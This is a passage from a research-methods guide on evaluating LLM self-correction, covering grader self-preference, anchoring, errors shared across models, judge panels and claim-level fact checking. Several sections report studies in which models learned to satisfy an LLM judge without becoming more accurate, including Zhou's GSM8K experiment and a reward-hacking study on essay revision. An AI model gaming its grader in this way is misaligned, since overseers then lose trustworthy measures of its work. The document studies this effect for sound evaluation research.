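With 200 answers in each combination, an acceptance rate of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect problems as large as GPT-4o's.

If the grader rejects many false answers that match a false reference, its score does not measure agreement with the reference. The researcher can try a stricter prompt or another model, or use string matching for short answers. Repeating the test with the grader's own wrong answers as the false references would show whether it rejects answers because they differ from its own.

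Passing the test shows only that the grader follows the references. Such a grader will reproduce every error in them, so people also need to check the references.

### Rechecking answers that moved away from the reference

The most useful questions to recheck are those where the first answer matched the reference and the last one did not. They include every case in which revision corrected an error that was also in the reference, and every case in which it changed a correct answer that had matched the reference to a wrong one. There are usually few enough for people to check them all.

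Most of these changes will probably be ordinary mistakes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. An automated check found that the reference was right in 65.4% of cases and wrong in 23.8%, with most of the rest uncertain. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of Islamic scholarship, experts reviewed 462 questions that automatic checks had flagged, correcting 112 and leaving 350 unchanged. Even agreement among many models is therefore weak evidence that a reference is wrong.

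Checking only the answers that moved away from the reference would bias the result, because any reference errors found this way can only raise the measured gain. The researcher should also check the answers that moved to the reference, which would reveal cases like the Sahara. Checking a random sample of the remaining questions gives an estimate of how many of their references are wrong.

People checking the answers should not see the reference or know which answer came first. In Feng and colleagues' study, two people judged each answer separately, seeing only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. They disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, which a third person settled. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four models to flag suspect labels for people to review, and separated ambiguous examples from wrong ones. That separation is useful here because we can't tell from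 an ambiguous question whether revision helped.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* first listed one reference as wrong because it included a $500 workshop fee that seemed to have no source. The auditors then reread the conversation and found that the user had mentioned paying it. Recording the evidence for every decision makes such mistakes easier to find.

After correcting the references, the researcher has to grade both the first and the last answers again. In the example with 1,000 questions, the 20 first answers that shared the reference's mistake now count as wrong and their revisions count as right. With the 20 ordinary repairs, this raises the measured gain from 0 to 40 answers.

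## Testing whether critic and grader share the generator's errors

Suppose a generator gives 300 wrong answers. A critic that misses 20% of them leaves 60 in place. If the critic misses 70%, because it learned the same false facts as the generator, 210 remain. A grader that also learned those false facts will mark most of the 210 correct. An accurate reference limits this problem, but some graders override the reference with their own knowledge, and others have no reference.

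A critic or grader can miss the generator's errors for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own text | A model rates its own answer above an equally good one from another model | A different model as critic or grader |
| Common false belief | Generator and grader would both name the Sahara as the largest desert | Evidence from outside the models |
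| Sway by the answer shown | The grader would name Antarctica if asked, but accepts "the Sahara" when it sees that answer | Having the grader answer the question before it judges |

### One model as writer and critic

In an early study of this problem, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how much models overrate their own work. They defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own text and the true score:

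self-bias = (1/n) × Σᵢ (model's scoreᵢ − true scoreᵢ)

Large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this average, so the researchers also measured how lopsided the differences were, on a scale from 0 (symmetric) to 1.

One of their tests was translation from Yoruba into English. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, with a minimum score of −25. Each model criticised and rewrote its translation for ten rounds, and a rewrite replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score. A graduate student then scored 50 translations per model from before and after revision.

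| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement, so the growth came from the models giving their own work higher scores. One source sentence described mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4's translation described healthy rats that had developed it. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently" but did not correct the error. Its own score for the translation rose from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 both times.

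Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased critic, because keeping only the rewrites with better scores leads to a winner's curse. In a related experiment, selection raised LLaMA2-7B's self-bias from 8.75 when it scored a single translation of its own to 20.9 when it chose the best of 32.

Self-bias fell and the translations improved when Xu and colleagues gave the models feedback from a program with access to the reference translation. The program reported the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. Human raters' score for GPT-4's translation of the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions, so GPT-4 could fix the error once the program had located it. However, this feedback drew on the reference, so the improvement is not evidence of intrinsic self-correction. The experiments also used older models and did not test the models' recall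 of facts.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A model that rates its own answers highly may simply have written good answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate bias from merit. Stronger models preferred their own responses more often, but much of this preference was justified because their responses were better.

The model's undeserved preference for its own answers persisted mainly on questions it had answered badly. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to favour the ones they gave. This is a problem for self-correction, which depends on the model's judgment of its own wrong answers. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias.

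Earlier studies probably overstated self-preference. A model that is unsure about a hard question is likely to answer it badly and also to misjudge anyone's answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a control for this uncertainty, and found that the uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance. If most of the apparent bias comes from a lack of knowledge, replacing the grader with another model that knows no more will not remove it.

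*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers. Each model then chose twice between its own answer and one with nearly the same score, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a designated answer when both came from other models. The subtraction was meant to allow for general preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

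| Model | Chose its own answer both times | Chose the designated answer both times | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Greater capability did not guarantee fairness. Even versions of the same model differed, with DeepSeek-V3.2 showing a self-preference of +22.6 points. Researchers therefore need to test the particular model they use.

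Only 2% of these prompts were classed as question answering, and two other models judged which answers were equal in quality. When three experts grouped a set of especially similar answers by quality, they agreed with the models' classification for 79.8% of pairs. Two answers with the same overall score may still differ in factual accuracy.

Self-preference also affects the gain in score from revision less than a single score. The generator wrote both the first and the last answers, so a constant bonus for its style raises both scores equally and cancels out in the difference. The gain is still distorted if revision makes the text more typical of the grader's own writing. Very short answers have hardly any style to favour, because an answer such as "Wout Weghorst" is the same text whichever model wrote it.

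### What the grader sees of earlier rounds

A model can also overrate a revision because it has read the conversation that led to it. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. For five rounds, the judge scored each essay against a written rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities later scored the essays with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

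When GPT-3.5 judged its own essays, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 score the same essays without seeing the conversation, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. The model and the essays were the same in both cases, so a fixed preference for its own writing cannot explain the inflated scores.

The gap between human and model scores was also largest when author and judge saw the same earlier rounds, and was no longer statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human scorers agreed that its later essays improved. Essay quality is a matter of taste, so the size of the effect may not carry over to facts. The effect is still easy to guard against by giving the grader one answer at a time, without the critique, the round number or any earlier draft.

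Earlier scores can also influence a grader. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and included a previous score, drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Scores for answers to factual questions fell by an average of 0.34 points. The share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4 or higher fell by 22 percentage points.

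On an industrial classification task, putting a wrong earlier label in the prompt blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to that label. In a follow-up on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the extra information reduced the overall effect on scores.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of the previous score, because the prompt also included an attempt count. All the previous scores were also low, so the results do not show that a high score would raise later ones. They still suggest that a loop should not pass one round's score to the next critic, since a wrong verdict could then persist through every later round.

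### False facts that models have in common

Using another model as the critic or grader removes self-preference, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions from the MMLU dataset on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both answered incorrectly.

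| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on more errors than models from different companies. Among models on Hugging Face, those with the same basic architecture also agreed on more errors. Accurate models agreed on wrong options more than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had developed them. A strong grader from another company may therefore still share the generator's errors.

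These percentages reflect more than shared false beliefs. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so a comparison with random choice exaggerates the models' similarity. Reference errors exaggerate it further, because two models that give the right answer appear to share an error when the reference is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question where the reference answer is B but all four models tested chose D. It also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

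Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers to grade the other models. Under this rule, a model gets credit for a wrong answer if the grader would give the same one, and loses credit for a right answer if the grader would be wrong:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = (both wrong, same answer) − (model right, grader wrong)

The graders overrated most models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated models that were more accurate.

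Suppose a generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader accepts only answers that match its own. The grader would answer 65 of those 70 correctly. Both would get another 15 questions wrong, giving the same wrong answer on 9 of them. The judged accuracy is then 65 + 9 = 74%, which is 4 points too high. If revision changes the generator's answers on the other 6 to match the grader's wrong answers, the judged accuracy rises to 80%, although the true accuracy is still 70%.

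Multiple-choice questions make such coincidences more likely, since two guessing models have only a few options. Models that write their own answers can be wrong in many more ways, but the available studies still show considerable overlap. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust that referred to things that do not exist. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. A second model may therefore confirm a made-up name because it would have produced the same one.

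*HalluScore* (2026) compared which questions led different models to hallucinate. The overlap was 65.8% between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and often below 35% between GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5 also hallucinated less, which tends to lower its overlap with models that hallucinate often. Two models that fail on the same question may give different false answers, in which case the second can still reject the first one's answer.

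### Improvements that a grader misses

A grader's blind spots can also hide real improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good responses, for example by swapping a name or reversing cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the responses twice, once with feedback that explained how to fix the error and once without feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the better revision.

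The most informative cases were those in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge preferred the fixed version in only 54.6% of these cases. In the others, it chose the version that still had the error or declared a tie. For Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed version about 81% of the time. The stronger judge could often recognise errors that Qwen could not fix alone, but it tended to struggle with those that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix alone.

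A further test supports this explanation. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the correct version 87.7% of the time for errors Qwen could fix by itself and 72.2% of the time for errors Qwen had needed feedback to fix. When Qwen judged its own revisions, it was right 67.6% of the time, about 13 percentage points less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The judge could usually detect the inserted errors when little else differed. It preferred the original response to a nearly identical version containing the error at least 96.6% of the time. The revisions also differed from the originals in style and structure. The researchers found that revisions without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which may have distracted the judge.

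In conversations with real users, when Gemini 3 Flash's revision fixed the problem, the judge preferred the fixed version only 34% of the time. That figure is less reliable because another model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and it agreed poorly with human judgments on this data. The main tests are also limited, since they were mostly mathematics and code. Still, they suggest that a model grader may undervalue the loops most likely to work, those in which outside information lets the generator make a correction it could not make alone.

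*Do Before You Judge* reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8% for identifying right answers to questions it could answer itself, and 32.7% on the rest. The gap overstates how much worse the model judges answers to questions it cannot answer, because the models it judged also gave fewer right answers to those questions, which lowers F1 by itself.

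### Graders from other families and panels of graders

Developers often release several models with similar designs and training, known as a family. Choosing a grader from outside the generator's family should make their errors less similar, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this helps. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

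p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent. The second is the additional overlap from correlation.

Suppose the critic misses 20% of the 300 wrong answers. The next table shows how many would get past both the critic and the grader, for several possible graders. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, respectively.

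| Grader | Share of wrong answers accepted | Correlation with the critic's errors | Wrong answers that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 29 |
| Another family | 20% | 0.26 | 24 |
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 12 |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 19 |

A grader from another family helps a little here, but a more accurate one from the same family helps more. Experiments also suggest this. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge fixed true and false claims, and estimated their verdicts from internal activations as well as written answers. With one method of reading the activations, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not help.

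When two models gave written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims they both accepted were false. The models judged fixed claims rather than their own or each other's answers, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more strongly when one model judges another's text.

Adding more graders has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

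Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with this correlation cannot raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

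All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes made little difference because every method used the same correlated votes.

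Unanimous verdicts were still right 90.9% of the time, so agreement is evidence of correctness. It is weaker evidence than you would expect from nine judges, since nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together. The task also differs from factual recall in that people disagree about many of these sentence pairs, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

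A panel of four models from different families did better on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where it was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) traces four of the six to conventions or assumptions the models shared. On one question, all four models gave energy per mole, while the reference gave it per gram. More votes from similar models would not have revealed the mismatch.

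### A check that the grader never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a grader's verdicts can differ from the truth when a model learns to satisfy it. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then judged its own answers without a reference. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Zhou prompted the model for short, structured answers with its reasoning mode off, which kept its accuracy low.

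Zhou separately compared each final answer with the known solution. Zhou did not use this comparison in prompts or training, so the model could not learn to exploit it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |

When Zhou used the judge to reward answers, the judge's pass rate rose by 22 points but accuracy did not increase. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the known solution, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's scores did not become more inflated. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not from training in general.

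The gap between judged and true accuracy follows from the two kinds of error that a judge can make:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance − accuracy × false rejection

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, or about 51 points. The first product is the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that were right but rejected. Training raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers to about 90%, and the gap grew to 73.5 points.

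The same formula shows how a self-correction study can overstate its gain. Suppose revision raises true accuracy from 60% to 62%, and the grader always accepts 95% of right answers. If it accepts 20% of wrong first answers but 35% of wrong final answers, measured accuracy rises from 65% to 72.2%, a gain of 7.2 points instead of the true 2. Checking the grader only on first answers would miss this, because it accepts a larger share of wrong answers after revision. A later section explains how to correct scores for such errors.

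Wrong answers that had become convincing to Qwen3-4B also convinced other models. The next table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

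The panel in the last row used the strictest possible rule, yet after training it still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three training runs, and 65% on average. Using the panel's verdict as the reward did not help either, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. Formatting can sway a grader, but Zhou found that the newly accepted answers were shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

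These results do not apply directly to factual self-correction. The main experiment used arithmetic with reasoning suppressed, and training changed the model's weights over many examples, whereas a self-correction loop changes only the text. When the model could reason at length, the gap shrank to about 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, the closest of these tests to factual recall, the model began with 89% of its answers right, and after training the judge's pass rate was 4 points below the true accuracy rather than above it.

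Inflation can occur without training, though. In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each coding problem and chose the one it judged best. The gap between its verdicts and the programs' test results grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the best of 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A loop that keeps whichever draft its critic prefers makes a similar selection, usually from fewer drafts.

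### Having the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B accepted most of the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment, even though it could solve 93% of the problems when it worked on them separately. False beliefs shared with the generator cannot explain this, so the answer in the prompt must have influenced its judgment.

When instructed to solve the problem again before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" and its own solution before comparing, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. False acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate was still in the prompt. Both figures come from a test on 128 problems. On the full set of 1,319 problems, hiding the candidate until the judge had answered gave a false acceptance rate of about 1%, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

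Answering first works only if the judge can find the right answer. In the coding experiment, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7B model, whose own programs were mostly wrong. Longer reasoning may also explain some of the improvement. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma generator, the judge that answered first could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

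A model can also sway a judge from another family. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain option. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of these questions correctly by itself, but only 40.0% after reading the reasoning and answer of Qwen2.5-72B, which had seen the same cue. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in the same role, so a model's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how well it will review another model's answers.

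Having the judge answer the question before grading cannot expose a false belief it shares with the generator. Suppose the generator names the Sahara as the largest desert. If the judge has learned the same error, it will also answer the Sahara, find that the answers match and accept. The judge's answer may be wrong for the same reason as the generator's even if nothing in the prompt influenced it.

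The rate of such failures depends on how often the judge would give the same wrong answer without seeing it. Let s be the judge's accuracy on questions that the generator got wrong, and m the share of the judge's own errors that match the generator's. Then

false acceptance after answering first = (1 − s) × m

In Zhou's experiment, s was above 90% because the judge could reason and the generator could not. When the task is to recall facts, both roles may rely on the same faulty memory. If the judge can answer only 20% of the questions the generator missed, and repeats the generator's wrong answer on 60% of the rest, it will accept 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the wrong answers. Zhou also notes that strongly correlated errors would weaken the method's guarantee.

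*Do Before You Judge* found that such a judge may also reject right answers when its own answer is wrong. Correcting "the Sahara" to "Antarctica" could therefore lower measured accuracy.

### Finding the cause in a particular study

A researcher can find out which of these problems affects a critic or grader by asking it the same questions in a new conversation that contains neither the generator's answer nor the reference. The researcher then takes a sample of answers that people have already confirmed to be wrong, from both the first and last rounds, and groups them by what the grader answered on its own.

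| Grader's own answer | If it often accepts the generator's wrong answer, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Right | Sway by the answer shown |
| The same wrong answer | A common false belief |
| A different wrong answer | Sway, or a tendency to accept anything plausible |

Suppose the sample contains 200 wrong final answers. When asked the questions itself, the grader gives the same wrong answer as the generator to 60 of them. It accepts 45 of those 60 answers (75%) but only 14 of the other 140 (10%), which suggests that the grader and generator share the same factual errors. Requiring the grader to answer each question before judging would then change little. If it instead accepted 70 of 100 wrong answers to questions that it could answer correctly, that requirement would be worth trying.

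A single answer per question may be misleading, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Asking each question several times shows whether the grader gives the same wrong answer consistently or only occasionally.

For longer answers, a test of self-preference also needs wrong answers from other models that make the same false claim about the same question, at a similar length. If the grader accepts the generator's version more often than the others, but does not show the same preference when a different model replaces the generator, the likely reason is that the generator's answers match the grader's own style. Running this test on both first and last answers shows whether the preference grows with revision.

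Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A researcher writes two claims of which exactly one must be true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, and asks two models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. The share of pairs where this happens is a minimum estimate of their shared errors.

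For facts, the pair could be "Antarctica is larger than the Sahara" and "Antarctica is smaller than the Sahara". Davidson and colleagues found that a model can confirm both an old fact and its replacement. A pair like this could also reveal this if the researcher words the claims so that only one can be true.

The check misses consistent errors. If both models accept that Antarctica is smaller and reject that it is larger, their answers look like agreement on a true fact. In an example by Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6 and misses the other 4. A low result therefore doesn't prove that the models share few errors, especially if they were trained to answer such pairs consistently.

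Disagreement between models can help people decide which answers to check first, but it cannot reveal an error that every model accepts. People should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that the critic, the grader and any other models all passed.

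## Checking revised answers against evidence and experts

Revision can improve some sentences in a long answer and make others worse. A single rating of a revised biography or medical answer hides this, so researchers split long answers into claims and check each one against evidence. Programs can do much of this work, but they make enough mistakes that people need to check their results.

### Splitting an answer into claims

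In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of scoring for biographies. They split each text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 of these on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

To verify the invented sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 and liked to read poetry on trains," a checker could split it into three claims and compare each with an encyclopedia article.

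| Claim | Evidence in the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw. | It gives Warsaw as her birthplace. | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. | She won it in 1903. Her 1911 prize was in chemistry. | Contradicted |
| She liked to read poetry on trains. | It does not mention this. | Undecided |

The usual score is precision, the share of claims that are supported, which is one third here. Min and colleagues hired people to check ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia and found a precision of 58.3%. They also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each fact against retrieved passages. SAFE, a 2024 method, extends the idea to other topics. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence.

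FActScore has no "undecided" label, so a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against the model. For example, annotators marked the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* as unsupported because neither her page nor the film's mentioned it. The score therefore can't distinguish a revision that deletes a false claim, which improves the answer, from one that deletes an obscure true claim, which only makes the answer easier to check.

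Scores can also depend more on the choice of evidence than on the choice of model. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared several ways of training models to be more accurate. They first checked biographies against web search results with VeriScore, a program similar to SAFE. When they checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the models' ranking changed.

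Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims without seeing the program's verdicts. Where the two agreed, the program was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its rejections therefore need more checking than its acceptances, at least on this material. The splitting step is also unreliable. Two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. A study of revision should use the same evidence and splitting method for first and last answers, and repeat the scoring to see how much it varies.

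### When an answer improves by saying less

Suppose a first answer makes 20 claims, 12 of them true. One revision deletes six false claims and three true ones. Another corrects four false claims and deletes nothing.

| Version | True claims | False claims | Precision | F1, target of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Revision by deletion | 9 | 2 | 82% | 0.58 |
| Revision by correction | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.80 |

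Deletion gives the highest precision, although that version contains the fewest true claims. The last column uses a measure that Amatya and colleagues also report. It sets a target number of supported claims, K, and defines recall as

recall = min(1, supported claims / K)

F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula as token F1. Deletion lowers this F1 score slightly, while correction raises it considerably.

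*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model that states only one safe fact gets perfect precision. Amatya and colleagues saw something close to this when one training method shortened biographies to about a sentence and reduced the average number of supported claims from 12.0 to 0.4. The resulting model had the highest precision of all the models tested, at 37.4%, and the lowest F1.

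Changing the target K can move F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers, and a model can reach the target by padding its answer with true but irrelevant statements. When the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims as supported, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions.

Shortening an answer does not raise precision much unless the model picks out the false claims to remove. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2 70B's biographies to ten sentences, precision rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. The 15.5-point gain from their verification loop, described earlier, therefore probably required some ability to tell true claims from false ones. The loop can also remove wrong answers without losing many right ones. On lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, it reduced the average number of wrong names from 4.05 to 1.52, while the average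 number of right names fell only from 0.55 to 0.52.

Totals can still hide losses, because an answer that loses five true claims and gains five others has the same number as before. A researcher can find these losses by matching the claims in the first and last answers and marking each one as kept, changed, lost or added. The effect of revision is then

change in true claims = corrected − broken + true claims added − true claims lost

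Here "corrected" counts false claims that revision changed into true ones, and "broken" counts the reverse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured such losses in research reports. They tested five agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. Experts had listed the points that a good report on each question should cover. When the researchers told the agents only to reflect on and revise their reports, the agents removed or weakened 8.5% to 20.5% of the points they had already covered.

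LangChain's agent had the lowest rate, and its coverage rose by a net 3 to 4 percentage points after revision. Perplexity's agent had the highest rate. Its coverage fell by 5 to 7 points, and 68% of its revised reports had no citations. All five agents could search the web, so this was not intrinsic self-correction, but the same losses could occur in any loop that rewrites a whole text.

Some claims also matter more than others. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of a question about how many planets there are. An answer that leaves out "eight planets" gets the same precision and recall as one that leaves out "Venus is a planet", although only the first fails to answer the question. Researchers can mark the claims that answer the question directly and report them separately.

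### A medical correction loop, checked by hand

Most studies of claim-level correction accept the checking program's verdicts as true. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked those verdicts. They wrote 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines, 100 based on real patients and 60 on specific facts. A practising internist reviewed and approved every question.

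GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five retrieved guideline passages. It labelled claims as supported, refuted or unverifiable, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted ones, up to three times. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

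In the first round of checking, the verifier flagged claims 606 times. The researchers examined every flag by hand, and the internist confirmed the ones they classed as genuine errors.

| What the audit found | Flags |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supported the claim, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 |
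| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the verifier's flags marked real errors, depending on the retrieval method. An evaluation that counted every flag as an error would have reported about twice as many errors as the verifier had correctly identified.

The same claim could be flagged several times, so the 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims. The next table shows what happened to the 59 incorrect claims and the 75 correct claims that the verifier had refuted.

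| Result of the loop | Genuine errors | Correct claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened until the verifier stopped objecting | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into a new error | 4 | 15 |
| Left unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop fully corrected almost two thirds of the genuine errors, which is a good result for dense medical material, but it also turned a fifth of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. If a verifier keeps flagging a correct claim as wrong, the generator has to leave the claim unchanged despite the feedback, weaken it or make it false.

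Overall, the loop still helped substantially. The verifier flagged genuine errors in only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. Masimov and colleagues compare these 32 answers with the 284 genuine errors flagged at the start and describe the improvement as roughly tenfold. But an answer can contain several errors, and the 32 answers contained 49, so the number of flagged errors fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49.

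Correction introduced 17 of those 49 errors (35%). The verifier still flagged another 27 claims in the final answers that had been correct all along, and the loop had rewritten them as if they were wrong.

These counts leave out errors that the verifier never flagged. To estimate how common those were, the internist, who did not see any model's verdict, reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers put the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. All five were small deviations. Two answers, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

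The verifier accepted 14,274 claims. At an error rate of 3.2%, about 452 of these were wrong, with an interval of 95 to 963. That estimate is more than the 284 genuine errors the verifier flagged, and amounts to about one wrong claim for every four answers. The loop removed most of the errors it found, but if the estimate is roughly correct, the 1.7% figure greatly understates how many answers contained an error.

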